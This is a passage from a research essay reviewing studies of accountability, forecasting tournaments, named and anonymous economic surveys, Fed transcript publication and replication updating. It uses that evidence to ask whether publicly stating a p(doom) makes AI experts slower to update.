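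| | Anonymous | Listener's views unknown | Liberal listener | Conservative listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts first, then ratings | 1.56 | 2.05 | 1.66 | 1.76 |
| Ratings first, then thoughts | 1.64 | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.47 |

People thought in the most complex way when they expected to talk to someone whose views they didn't know and had not yet taken a position themselves. Tetlock and colleagues think these people were trying to anticipate objections from either side. After people had taken a position, expecting a conversation made their thinking less complex, and they mostly wrote down reasons why they were right, which Tetlock and colleagues call defensive bolstering. Neither effect was huge. Even the most thoughtful group averaged well below 3 for complexity, so many of its members were still writing one-sided notes.

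All the participants who expected a conversation knew about it before they rated the policies, so the experiment compares thinking before and after a commitment but doesn't test whether the timing of the notice matters. Tetlock had tested that in an earlier study, in which people read evidence from a murder trial. Readers of such evidence tend to give too much weight to whatever comes first and update too little on the rest. Expecting to justify their verdict removed this bias, but according to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's early work, it helped only people who knew they would have to justify their verdict before they saw the evidence.

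In *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock reviewed research on when accountability weakens biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse. They concluded that people are most self-critical when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know.

The audience's views have to be unknown because otherwise people can take the easier option of agreeing with them. In the 1989 experiment, Tetlock and colleagues also scored the ratings from 1 to 7, with higher numbers for more liberal opinions. Among people who wrote their thoughts first, the average was 4.80 for anonymous people, 5.49 for those expecting a liberal listener and 4.37 for those expecting a conservative one. People who gave their ratings first hardly shifted. This surprised Tetlock and colleagues, who had thought conformity was automatic.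 People seem to have needed time to imagine the listener's point of view before they moved towards it.

Such a shift can be temporary. In an interview published by Government Executive (2017), Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's views and snap back when the audience leaves. An expert might likewise give a higher p(doom) at a conference on AI risk than in private. If the expert later gives a lower figure elsewhere, the change may look like a response to evidence even though only the audience has changed.

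Taking a position anonymously did not simplify people's thinking. The scores of 1.56 and 1.64 in the table differ by no more than chance would produce. This fits poorly with Deutsch and Gerard's finding that students became far more resistant to the majority after writing on unsigned sheets that nobody would collect. But Tetlock and colleagues measured the complexity of people's thoughts and gave them no new evidence, so an anonymous rating might still have been hard to revise. Giving a rating first may have affected which arguments came to mind. Most participants leaned liberal, and the anonymous ones listed an average of 2.26 liberal thoughts per issue when they gave their ratings first, compared with 1.75 when they wrote their thoughts first. Tetlock and colleagues tested this difference only for all the groups combined, where it was highly significant.

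The researchers had also promised to keep the written thoughts confidential, even for people who expected a conversation. So these people were not bolstering their positions just to impress a reader, although they may have been rehearsing what they would say in the conversation.

A podcast guest who gives a p(doom) and then defends it for months is in the situation that produced the simplest thinking in Tetlock's studies. An expert who agrees to write a report on AI risk, knowing that reviewers with unknown views will question it, is closer to the situation that produced the most complex thinking. Few AI experts are in the second situation, because they usually know what their colleagues and regular readers think, and most formed a view long before anyone asked for a number.

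Job insecurity may make people more reluctant to change course. Tetlock and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which people managing a failing policy were most likely to put more resources into it when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

### Political experts whose predictions failed

Tetlock also ran a long forecasting study, which he reported in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). About 280 people whose work involved political or economic analysis gave probabilities for events over many years, and Tetlock compared their answers with what happened. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes the study as the first large-scale geopolitical forecasting exercise. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, which introduces an essay by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, notes that the experts made these judgments in isolation and that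 formal statistical models beat all of them.

For some questions, Tetlock also collected the figures needed to calculate how much an expert should update. Before the event, experts estimated how likely their own view of the situation was to be right, how likely an outcome was if that view was right, and how likely the same outcome was if the main rival view was right. The last two estimates give the likelihood ratio, which people who publicly state a p(doom) usually don't provide.

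Suppose an expert is 70% confident in a theory that implies a 20% chance that a government will fall, while the rival theory implies an 80% chance. If the government falls, the expert's confidence should drop to about 37%, because the odds in favor of their theory go from 7:3 to 7:12. An expert who drops only to 60% has made less than a third of the change implied by their earlier answers.

Experts whose predictions failed generally changed their views less than this standard required. Edge (2013) quotes Tetlock describing pundits as overconfident and "reluctant to change their minds in response to new evidence". But the experts differed a good deal. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who apply one big idea everywhere, and foxes, who draw on many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that foxes were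 the better Bayesians, and in a second summary, *Expert Political judgment*, that they were also more likely to remember their mistakes.

Part of the difference in updating may come from how Tetlock sorted the experts. According to the economist John Kay, people counted as hedgehogs if they agreed, for example, that the most common error in decision-making is to give up good ideas too quickly. People who believe this would be expected to give up their ideas slowly. The results still show that people's general attitude to changing their minds predicts what they do in particular cases, but not that having one big theory makes them stubborn.

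Experts whose predictions were wrong had many ways to explain the error. Some said that the conditions for their prediction had never been met, or that an unforeseeable shock had intervened. Others said that the predicted event had almost happened, or that it was still coming and only their timing was wrong. Some said that politics is unpredictable, or that they had erred in the better direction, because overestimating a threat was safer than underestimating it. Experts who had called an outcome unlikely could also point out that unlikely things sometimes happen.

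Any of these excuses can be true. An event with a probability of 20% should happen one time in five, and a forecaster who gave it that figure is not much at fault when it happens. The benchmark already allows for this. The expert in the example above gave the government a 20% chance of falling, and should still lose confidence in the theory when the government falls. A fair-minded expert would also examine correct predictions as closely as failed ones, to see whether they had nearly gone wrong.

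Both sides of the debate about AI can make similar defences. Someone who predicted disaster by a certain year can say the date was slightly off, and someone who predicted that AI systems would never be able to do a certain task can say that a system which does it isn't doing it in the relevant sense.

The experts in Tetlock's book resisted changing their minds. The public never saw their forecasts, so they could not have been protecting a published number, and Collins mentions that they faced no serious stakes or public shaming. They may have been protecting theories on which they had built careers, and some had surely defended those theories in print. They may also have wanted to be consistent with what they had told Tetlock, or simply have held strong beliefs already. The study can't separate these explanations, but it does show that keeping forecasts private is not enough to make experts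 update properly.

Kay writes that the more famous experts forecast worse, and that people consulted bad forecasters more often than good ones. CXO Advisory, in a chapter-by-chapter summary of the book, attributes this to the media's preference for decisive, flamboyant hedgehogs over foxes, who hedge. If so, fame doesn't necessarily make forecasters worse, since journalists may be choosing people who were already overconfident. The same preference could shape the public record of p(doom), because a guest who says 90% or 0% makes a better headline than one who gives a range of 3% to 30% and would change it next month.

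### A score for every day

The Good Judgment Project, a research team that Tetlock helped lead, gave people much stronger reasons to keep their estimates up to date. It won a forecasting tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. The team recruited volunteers through mailing lists, blogs, personal contacts and news coverage, and asked them for probabilities of events such as a country's leader losing power by a given date.

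The project used a Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, double the simple squared gap between forecast and outcome (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020, *Small steps to accuracy*). After a person's first forecast on a question, the project scored their latest forecast every day the question was open. Their score on the question was the average of these daily scores.

This scoring penalized forecasters who were slow to update. Suppose a question is open for 90 days, the event doesn't happen, and a forecaster starts at 40%. After 30 days, news arrives that should bring the forecast down to 10%. A forecaster who updates to 10% immediately will score 0.12 on the question, where lower is better. One who stays at 40% will score 0.32. A researcher who said 40% on a podcast and has not thought about it since faces no such penalty.

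The project gave anyone who forecast on at least 25 questions a gift certificate worth $150 or $250, regardless of accuracy. But forecasters could see their own scores and ranks, and a leaderboard displayed the 50 most accurate people in each experimental group. At the end of each season, the project named the top 2% superforecasters and invited them to work in teams with one another. Forecasters therefore had a kind of reputation, which depended on accuracy. Someone who changed a forecast from 60% to 20% would gain standing if 20% turned out to be more accurate. The forecasters Atanasov and colleagues mainly studied worked independently, without seeing one another's estimates.

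### Small, frequent revisions

Atanasov and colleagues analysed forecasts from 515 people on 481 questions, half of which were open for 81 days or less. They included only people who had revised a forecast on at least ten questions, and excluded forecasts that superforecasters made after their promotion. The average person made an initial forecast and one revision per question, and changed their forecast by an average of 20 percentage points when they revised. After their promotion, superforecasters averaged 5.1 forecasts per question and changed them by an average of 11 points at a time.

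The most accurate forecasters made small, frequent revisions. Atanasov and colleagues used half of the questions to split people at the median on the size and frequency of their revisions, then measured their accuracy on the other half. The average Brier score was 0.29 for people who made small, frequent revisions, 0.37 for large, frequent ones, 0.39 for small, infrequent ones and 0.43 for large, infrequent ones. An earlier analysis of the project, *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), also identified frequent updating as a mark of good forecasters, along with open-mindedness, political knowledge and time spent deliberating.

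Revising often and revising in small steps seem to be linked to accuracy in different ways. People who revised often were no more accurate than others at the start of a question but considerably more accurate by the end, presumably because they had taken in more news. They logged in more often and clicked on more news links. People who made small revisions were more accurate from the start, so the small size of their revisions was mainly a sign that they had less to correct.

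Atanasov and colleagues warn against simply telling forecasters to make smaller changes. They recalculated each person's last forecast as though all of that person's revisions had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Shrinking the revisions made scores up to 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20 to 30% improved scores by about 0.3%. About 65% of people would have done better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones. The median forecaster should have made revisions about 10% larger.

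That is very mild under-updating, which is encouraging for anyone who fears that writing down a number makes people slow to change it. These forecasters had all put their first estimates on record, and when they revised them, they moved almost far enough. However, the recalculation could only stretch or shrink revisions that people had made. If someone gave 40% and never revised it, multiplying their revisions by 1.3 still leaves 40%. The average person attempted 113 questions and revised a forecast on only 43. On some of the other 70, there may have been no news worth acting on, but some people probably forgot or lost interest, and the recalculation misses any accuracy they lost as a result.

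Atanasov and colleagues also applied Augenblick and Rabin's test, which compares how much a forecast moves with how much uncertainty it removes. By that standard, forecasts moved too much on average, and only people who made small revisions moved about the right amount. A forecaster can move a great deal and still end too low, for example by going from 30% to 70%, back to 40% and then to 60% before an event happens. Frequent changes of mind therefore don't necessarily mean that an AI expert is updating well.

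About 19% of forecasts were confirmations, in which a forecaster logged in and entered the same number again. People who confirmed more often tended to be slightly less accurate. Atanasov and colleagues' model predicts a Brier score of 0.37 for someone who confirms 37% of the time and 0.35 for someone who almost never does. The pattern disappeared in several of their additional checks, including the one on superforecasters. An AI researcher who gives the same p(doom) in five interviews is also confirming a forecast, but at times chosen by the interviewers rather than the researcher.

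The project also randomly assigned about half the participants to a course of roughly an hour on finding base rates (how often similar events have happened before), combining sources and revising forecasts. The course improved accuracy by 8 to 10%. Trained participants made revisions that were 12% smaller and about 15% more frequent, although the difference in frequency could be due to chance. Atanasov and colleagues point out that the course gave no general advice to make small revisions. Trained participants probably made smaller revisions because base rates gave them better starting estimates.

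### Judging the forecast or the reasoning

In his laboratory work, Tetlock had mostly asked people to justify their reasoning, which psychologists call process accountability. Participants in the tournament were judged by their results, which is called outcome accountability. Many psychologists preferred process accountability because they worried that people judged only by results would become anxious, think less carefully and cling to failing choices.

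In the tournament's fourth year, the Good Judgment Project ran an experiment with 1,850 people and 137 questions. Everyone received the same training, and the project then randomly assigned people to be judged on accuracy, on process, or on an equal mixture of both. Process scores ran from 0 to 100. Half of the score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as forecasting often and following links to news. The other half came from other forecasters, who rated people's written reasons without seeing their probabilities.

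The averaged forecasts of people judged on accuracy had a Brier score of 0.28, compared with 0.33 for those judged on process and 0.30 for those judged on both. The gap between the accuracy and process groups was smaller for individual forecasters, at about 0.02. These two groups did about equally well on early questions, but the accuracy group did better later in the season. This suggests that people learned something from their results that they had not learned from the guidelines.

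Explanations from people judged on process led readers to revise a forecast 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for explanations from people judged on accuracy. When readers did revise, they became more accurate about as often, and by about as much, with either group's explanations. An audience that rewards good explanations may therefore get more convincing ones without getting better forecasts from the people who write them.

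The project also had a group that received no feedback on accuracy or process. Its averaged forecasts scored 0.41, far worse than 0.28, but its members had received no training and the researchers had not randomly assigned them from the main pool. A separate comparison found that training made no detectable difference to averaged forecasts, so lack of training probably doesn't explain the gap, but the people in the group may still have been different. This is the closest the project came to comparing scored forecasters with unscored ones, and it measured accuracy rather than how much people changed their forecasts in response to news.

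Outcome accountability is of little use for p(doom), since nobody can learn from the result of an extinction forecast. An audience can still examine an expert's reasoning, but the experiment gives some reason to doubt that this makes a probability much more accurate. The experiment also favoured judging by results, because clear answers arrived about three times a month. Without that feedback, the accuracy group would have had much less to learn from, and its advantage might have disappeared.

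### Whether scoring produces good updating

Everyone Atanasov and colleagues studied in the tournament was scored, so scoring can't explain why some of them updated so much better than others. How often a person revised on one half of the questions correlated at 0.98 with how often they revised on the other half. People who revised frequently also tended to know more about politics and to score higher on tests of open-mindedness. Some people apparently just have this habit, and a leaderboard may do more to attract them than to teach the habit to others. The tournament therefore doesn't establish that AI experts would revise their estimates well if somebody scored them.

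The participants had volunteered for a hobby in which people enjoy being wrong and trying again. Atanasov and colleagues then kept only those who had revised at least ten forecasts, though they found the same pattern when they relaxed this requirement. Superforecasters were also selected for accuracy, and once promoted they had teammates to learn from, so scoring alone can't explain their small, frequent revisions. The AI experts whose probabilities reach the public have usually been selected for something else, such as scientific achievement, a senior job or a willingness to speak plainly on camera. These criteria don't test how well someone updates, though they give no reason to expect bad forecasts.

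The questions also resolved quickly. Forecasters learned within a few months whether they had updated too little and could do better on the next question, and they often had this chance more than a hundred times. Experts who state a p(doom) for 2070 get no such practice. In the meantime, an audience can judge the number only by the reasons given for it, how closely it matches their own views, or how little it changes.

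Few of the forecasters had anything to lose by changing their minds. Their employers didn't know them for a particular probability that Zimbabwe's president would leave office, and Atanasov and colleagues point out that such questions arouse little political passion among mostly American forecasters. Someone who has founded an AI safety organisation, or who runs a company that sells AI, has friends, staff and funders who care whether their estimate rises or falls. The tournament shows that people can revise a recorded estimate quickly when they lose nothing by doing so and it improves their score. Experts may lose something by revising their public estimates of AI catastrophe, and they have no score to improve.

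The best pattern of revisions may also differ for AI. Atanasov and colleagues studied questions on which news often arrived in small pieces, such as a new economic figure or a shift in public mood. They caution that small revisions may not suit fields where large shifts are common, such as drug trials, which release a few very informative results. Some evidence about AI arrives gradually, but a new system can also do something that many experts thought was ten years away. An expert who doubles their p(doom) in response may be updating correctly, and a superforecaster's usual 11-point step would be a poor guide for how far to move.

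## Economic forecasters and central bankers who speak under their own names

The volunteers in the forecasting tournament lost nothing by changing their minds. Economists at banks and consultancies have more at stake, because clients and newspapers know them by their forecasts. Some long-running surveys print each economist's name beside the numbers, while others withhold the names. In 1993, members of the committee that sets US interest rates learned that the public would one day read what they said in meetings. These cases are the nearest thing to a field test of publicity. They provide fairly good evidence that an audience affects how close experts stay to other people's views, but much weaker evidence that it keeps them close to their own earlier numbers.

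### A test that needs no outcome

Economists usually forecast the same quantity several times before the official figure comes out. If they take in all the news each time, their expected next revision is always zero, so nobody should be able to predict it from their last one. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, used this to test whether forecasters update too slowly, by checking whether successive revisions of the same forecasts correlate. If upward revisions tend to follow upward ones, and downward revisions tend to follow downward ones, forecasters are absorbing news too slowly.

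Suppose that news in March should lower a growth forecast from 3% to 2%, and no more news arrives that year. One economist lowers the forecast to 2% at the next opportunity. Another closes half of the remaining gap with each new forecast.

| | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole change at once | 3.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Half the gap each time | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.25% | 2.125% |

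The slow economist's revisions are −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125 points, each half the one before. If news keeps arriving at random, a single series won't follow this pattern exactly, but over many forecasts each revision will still average half the previous one. For someone who closes 80% of the gap each time, it will average a fifth. In this simple case, comparing successive revisions shows how much of each update the forecaster leaves undone.

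One forecast that falls three times in a row doesn't prove slow updating, since bad news sometimes comes in runs. Over many forecasts, though, reversals should balance the runs. Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation between successive revisions in 50 of 51 tests. This is strong evidence of slow updating, but the tests can't show whether having an audience caused it.

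### Named and anonymous surveys

If speaking publicly under their own names makes economists slower to update, they should revise their forecasts faster when they are anonymous. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has about 40 participants. It publishes their answers under code numbers, so researchers can follow individuals without knowing their names. *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) quotes the economist Dean Croushore's 1993 explanation of this policy. He hoped that anonymity would free participants to take extreme positions they believed in, but acknowledged that some economists expected forecasts to be less accurate if nobody could hold participants to account.

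Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts varied more in the anonymous Philadelphia survey than in a comparable survey that named its participants. That fits Croushore's hope, but they thought it might also mean that anonymous forecasters exaggerate more. Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, note that the main patterns in how forecasters respond to news are essentially the same in the Philadelphia survey and in Blue Chip, which names its forecasters.

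Many economists give anonymous surveys the same forecasts they produced for a public audience, so a close match between anonymous and named forecasts doesn't show that names matter little. In 2013 the European Central Bank asked participants in its own anonymous survey whether they prepared a new forecast for it. More than 80% said they sent the latest one they already had, down from more than 90% in 2008. Marinovic and colleagues suggest that preparing a second forecast is inconvenient, and that economists may worry about the survey's editor noticing a discrepancy. A confidential survey of AI experts could also end up collecting public estimates if those with a well-known p(doom) repeat it.

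### Fitting in and standing out

Marinovic and colleagues describe two ways in which an audience can distort a forecast. In their model, an economist combines what everybody expects with private information, such as the results of their own analysis:

forecast = (1 − w) × common expectation + w × private information

An honest economist chooses the weight w according to how reliable the private information is. One who wants to seem well informed has a reason to choose a lower weight, because the audience will infer the private information from the forecast and later compare it with the outcome. Unusual private information is probably somewhat wrong, so the economist wants the audience to think the private information was closer to the common expectation.

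Competition for attention, by contrast, pushes economists away from the consensus. An economist who is right along with 40 others gets little credit, and can therefore benefit from exaggerating a difference of opinion in the hope of being right alone.

Using 1,318 growth forecasts that *Business Week* collected for 1972 to 2004, Marinovic and colleagues estimated that economists gave their private information a weight of 0.27, instead of the honest weight of 0.13. If everybody expected 3% growth and an economist's own analysis pointed to 5%, the honest forecast would be about 3.3%, but the economist would publish about 3.5%. Competition seems to have outweighed the wish to fit in. However, economists who overestimated the quality of their own analysis would produce the same result even if they ignored their audience. The estimate also assumes that all the economists started from the same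 expectation, so honest disagreement about how the economy works could look like exaggeration.

Comparing forecasters who benefit from publicity to different degrees gives more direct evidence. *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004) examines a *Wall Street Journal* survey that prints economists' names and employers. Its results suggest that independent forecasters, who need publicity to win clients, made more extreme predictions than economists at financial institutions. But the paper also cites a study that found differences between industries in the Livingston survey, which doesn't name its respondents, so the type of employer may matter for reasons other than publicity.

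In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) ran a laboratory experiment with 94 participants to test the incentive to fit in. Each ball had a coloured shell and a hidden core, both of which could be blue or orange. In one urn the shell always matched the core, and in the other the shell's colour gave no information about the core. A "reporter" told an "evaluator" the colour of a ball's shell. Reporters had to be truthful about blue shells but could say that an orange shell was blue. The evaluator then saw the core and estimated the probability that the ball came from the informative urn. The higher this estimate, the more the reporter earned.

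When eight in ten cores were blue, a reporter with an orange shell could expect to earn more by lying. Given how evaluators behaved, the expected rating was about 45% for calling the shell blue and about 35% for telling the truth. Reporters chose to be truthful 37% of the time. When only six in ten cores were blue, telling the truth earned slightly more, and reporters chose it 49% of the time. People were therefore more likely to hide a surprising observation when the audience already had a firm expectation, but many also hid it when doing so cost them money.

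Individual differences were larger than the effect of the incentive. About 41% of reporters mostly lied in both conditions and 30% mostly told the truth in both, while only 15% switched as the theory predicts.

Fitting in with other forecasters is different from being slow to update. An economist who always stays close to the average forecast has to revise whenever that average moves. Similarly, an AI expert who wants to agree with colleagues might change their p(doom) quickly if the colleagues changed theirs. The reporters in the laboratory had no earlier statement about the same ball to defend.

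### Newcomers and established figures

In 1996, Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole published a model of how people revise their own judgments. In the version that Marinovic and colleagues summarise, a manager makes a series of visible decisions about a situation that doesn't change. The manager knows how good their own information is, but the audience never sees the outcome and has to judge the quality of that information from the decisions alone.

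The timing of a revision matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two economists start with the same growth forecast, which is typically wrong by one percentage point. Each then gets a new private clue every quarter. The better-informed economist's clues are typically off by half a point, and the other's by two points. If both update correctly, the better-informed economist's first revision is typically 0.89 points and the other's is 0.45. By the fifth revision, the better-informed economist has almost settled on an answer and typically moves by only 0.11 points, while the other still moves by 0.24.

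An audience that understands this will see a large early revision as a sign of talent and a large late one as a sign that the earlier judgments were poor. Newcomers therefore have a reason to revise by more than they think is right, and established figures by less. Under this model, a researcher who has given a p(doom) of 10% for a decade would be reluctant to say 40%, because people might doubt the judgment behind the earlier estimate. But like Falk and Zimmermann's model, it assumes that the situation stays the same, so it applies less well when a new AI system gives the researcher an obvious reason for a large revision.

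The evidence from economists gives the model little support. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that as economists in the *Business Week* survey became older and more established, their forecasts became less accurate and further from other people's. An economist could stay far from the others by sticking to an unusual number for years, but the result doesn't suggest that established economists become cautious.

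The result may not be general either. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) reports findings that contradict it from the anonymous Philadelphia survey, and suggests that a difference in the two surveys' methods may explain the conflict. Anonymity may not be the explanation, since Mitchell and Pearce also found no effect of age in the *Wall Street Journal* survey, where everyone is named.

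Tilman Ehrbeck and Robert Waldmann examined how forecasters revised their forecasts in a 1996 study, which Marinovic and colleagues also summarise. Forecasters who made larger changes had larger errors, and those who raised a forecast tended to end up too high. Forecasters trying to look competent would be expected to imitate accurate ones by making smaller changes, so these results count against concern for reputation as the main cause of the errors.

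### Individuals who over-react and averages that lag

The strongest evidence against a general tendency to update too slowly comes from the Philadelphia survey. *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2017) found that individual forecasters typically over-reacted to news, while the average forecast under-reacted. Gemmi and Valchev repeated the analysis and got similar results. When individual economists raised their forecast of nominal GDP growth by one point, growth turned out about a quarter of a point lower than their new forecast. When the average forecast rose by one point, growth turned out about half a point higher than the new average.

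An average can lag even if every individual updates correctly. Suppose growth is falling from 3% to 1%, and each of 40 economists has a different noisy indicator that deserves half the weight in their forecast. Their forecasts will scatter around 2%, which is sensible given what each knows. But the errors in the indicators would largely cancel out, so someone who could see all 40 would forecast close to 1%. The average will keep falling in later rounds as the economists learn more. Similarly, a rise in the average p(doom) over three successive surveys of AI experts doesn't show that any individual expert is stubborn.

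The evidence that individuals over-react is less secure. If an economist accidentally enters too high a number, the mistake increases both the revision and the later error, which looks like over-reaction. When Gemmi and Valchev removed outliers more strictly, the estimates became noisier and moved much closer to zero. Even in the original data, over-reaction wasn't universal. *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts* (Adam, Kuang and Xie, 2025) found that individuals under-reacted when forecasting unemployment and the three-month Treasury rate.

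The same person can also be both stubborn and prone to over-reaction. Adam and colleagues separated the effect of newly published data from everything else that made economists revise their forecasts. The economists stayed too close to their own earlier forecasts for every variable and at every horizon, yet they usually over-reacted to information that was not in the published data. An AI expert could likewise stick to an old p(doom) when a widely reported result should change it, but change it too much after a private conversation or an idea of their own.

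Adam and colleagues explain both tendencies by overconfidence. Their models imply that economists underestimate the typical error in their private information by a factor of two to five. Economists also trust their earlier forecasts too much, because those were based partly on private information. On this explanation, people stick to their old forecasts even if nobody else has seen them.

Gemmi and Valchev prefer the explanation that forecasters want to stand out to an audience. In all 15 series they studied, economists gave too little weight to the previous quarter's average forecast, which everyone had seen. A wish to stand out would produce this pattern, but overconfidence predicts something similar. To distinguish the two, Gemmi and Valchev examined forecasts by the Federal Reserve's own staff, who write for the rate-setting committee and whose work the Fed publishes only after five years.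 Only two of the 11 staff series, both for government spending, showed over-reaction. Staff also gave public information about the right weight in most series, though consumer prices were another exception.

This is some of the best evidence that an audience distorts forecasts, but the distortion is mainly exaggeration. The comparison between the staff and the survey is also imperfect. The staff produce one joint forecast, while the survey has about 40 individual ones, so the estimates for the staff are much less precise. The staff also pool their information, which leaves less room for any one person to be overconfident about a private insight.

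### The Federal Reserve's committee after 1993

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, came closer to a before-and-after experiment. Staff had long taped its meetings to help write the minutes, and most members believed the staff later erased the tapes. In autumn 1993, under pressure from Congress, its chairman, Alan Greenspan, disclosed that verbatim transcripts of past meetings existed. The committee then agreed to publish transcripts after a delay of about five years. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said when they knew the public would eventually read it.

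A 2008 study by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that after 1993, members became less willing to voice disagreement with Greenspan's interest-rate proposals. The Fed had always made formal dissenting votes public, so the change affected the earlier stage of a meeting, when members could object without committing to vote against the chairman.

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a calmer economy that gave members less to argue about. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat addressed this in a 2018 study by comparing newer members with more experienced ones. Both groups faced the same economy, but newer members had less established reputations, so publication should have affected them more. The researchers measured what each member talked about using software that sorts the words in the transcripts into topics.

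Publication led the newer members to cover more topics and cite more figures when the committee discussed the economy, which suggests that they had prepared more thoroughly. It also led them to join in less when the committee discussed what to do about interest rates, and to keep closer to the topics Greenspan raised. Hansen, McMahon and Prat also estimated how much members influenced what others later talked about, and concluded that the gain in preparation probably outweighed the loss in open debate.

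Neither study measured whether members became slower to change their minds. A member who had stopped challenging Greenspan aloud might still have updated in private. But members who hear fewer objections have fewer reasons to update, so publicity could slow the group even if it doesn't make any individual more stubborn. Similarly, AI researchers who expect the public to read their discussions might prepare better arguments for their p(doom) while hearing fewer doubts from colleagues.

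### Forecasts that never resolve

Economists learn fairly soon whether they were right. The official figure for this year's growth will arrive within months, and a forecast of 4% becomes awkward to defend when most of the year's data point to 1%. AI experts face no comparable limit on how long they can keep an outdated p(doom), so economists' behaviour may understate how slowly p(doom) estimates can change.

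Economic models make conflicting predictions about what experts say when nobody can check their forecasts. In Marinovic and colleagues' model, forecasters who care only about their reputation, and whose audience never learns the outcome, repeat what the audience already expects. Meloso and colleagues predict the same for their reporters, although they didn't test it. AI experts have several audiences with very different expectations, so the safest probability for an expert's reputation might be 30% at an AI safety workshop and close to zero at a technology company. In Prendergast and Stole's model, by contrast, forecasters know the quality of their own information, and those new to the subject exaggerate to show how good it is.

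Nordhaus's test could help settle the question because it compares forecasts with each other rather than with outcomes. Researchers would have to ask the same experts the same question at regular intervals, with a fixed definition and deadline. If experts typically left a fifth of each update undone, researchers would need about 200 independent pairs of successive revisions to have a good chance of detecting the shortfall. Fifty experts who answered once a year for five years would supply 150 pairs, but these wouldn't be fully independent because the experts would be reacting to much the same news. Comparing experts who had published a p(doom) with experts who hadn't would partly solve this problem, since the news would affect both groups, but people with firmer views might be more likely to publish.

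The test would also need an adjustment for p(doom). Experts may correctly lower their probability of catastrophe before 2040 a little each year that nothing happens, and those reductions would look like slow updating. Like Augenblick and Rabin's test, it could miss the most stubborn people, who never revise their estimates.

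## Scientists whose published claims met contrary results

If taking a public position slows updating, scientists should be especially reluctant to give up results they published under their own names. Colleagues may associate a scientist with the same finding for decades, while an economist's forecast of this year's growth is out of date within months. Psychology offers a good test, because in the 2010s large teams began repeating well-known experiments and often failed to get the original results. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) reports that three large projects confirmed only 55% of the 51 prominent findings they tested.

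Psychologists who read about these repeat experiments, or replications, changed their minds, but by less than the evidence warranted. Most of them, however, were judging other people's work. The evidence on scientists whose own findings are in doubt comes mainly from imagined scenarios and voluntary confessions.

### Beliefs before and after a replication

McDiarmid recruited psychologists, from graduate students to faculty members, at conferences and through professional mailing lists. Each read summaries of three published experiments, then estimated the size of each effect and the probability that the true effect was more than trivial, which McDiarmid defined as a d above 0.1. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Participants didn't yet know they would see replications. Between a year and 18 months later, they read the replications'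 results and answered the same questions again, without a reminder of their first answers. The final analysis covered 1,096 people and 25 experiments.

From each person's first two answers, McDiarmid could calculate how far that person should move. Together the answers define a bell curve of the effect sizes the person considers plausible. Bayes' rule then combines this curve with the replication's result, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. Suppose someone's best guess is a d of 0.25, and they are 85% sure that the effect is more than trivial. The standard deviation of their curve, a measure of its spread, is then about 0.145. A replication finds a d of 0.05, with a margin of uncertainty (standard error) of 0.05. Precision is one divided by the square of the spread, which gives about 48 for the person's belief and 400 for the replication. The new best guess should be

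(48 × 0.25 + 400 × 0.05) / (48 + 400) ≈ 0.07

and the probability that the effect is more than trivial should fall from 85% to about 27%. Someone with a narrower curve should move less, so this standard makes allowance for people who had good reason to be confident at the start.

The average probabilities that an effect was more than trivial were as follows:

| Direction of the warranted change | Before | After | Warranted |
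|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| Up | 68% | 80% | 97% |

Psychologists therefore made about 60% of the warranted change when they should have lost confidence in an effect, and about 40% when they should have gained it. In log odds, the shares are 43% and 22%, but these figures are only approximate because they were calculated from averages.

Participants under-updated even though they gave their answers to researchers rather than publicly, and after more than a year few can have remembered the exact numbers. Similar under-updating among AI experts would therefore not be evidence that publishing a p(doom) had made them slower to update. But everyone in the study recorded a first estimate, so it can't show whether people who had never recorded one would have changed their views more.

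The shortfall also depends on how much people should trust a replication. McDiarmid's standard is based on the assumption that they trust it completely as a test of the original effect. Someone who saw a 40% chance that a replication was no test at all, perhaps because its setting differed in an important way, could reasonably change their view by about 40% less. McDiarmid partly addressed this by looking only at cases where participants gave the replication the highest ratings for quality and similarity to the original. Even then, participants ended at an average of 17% where the standard was 4%, and at 83% where it was 98%. The bell-curve assumption also matters, but people's curves would have to be about 2.75 times narrower than McDiarmid assumed to remove the shortfall.

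Many participants probably guessed that the study was about changing one's mind. Psychologists know that clinging to a belief looks bad, so some may have changed their views more than they would have in ordinary life.

### Personal investment and self-rated expertise

McDiarmid also asked participants how much they wanted each finding to be right, on a five-point scale from a strong preference that later research refute it to a strong preference that later research support it. For each step up the scale, participants lowered their probabilities by about eight percentage points more, although he had expected the people most invested in a finding to resist contrary results. The larger drops were largely because these people had started with higher probabilities and so had more room to lower them. Among people who started with the same confidence, each step up the scale was associated with a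 final probability about two points higher, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

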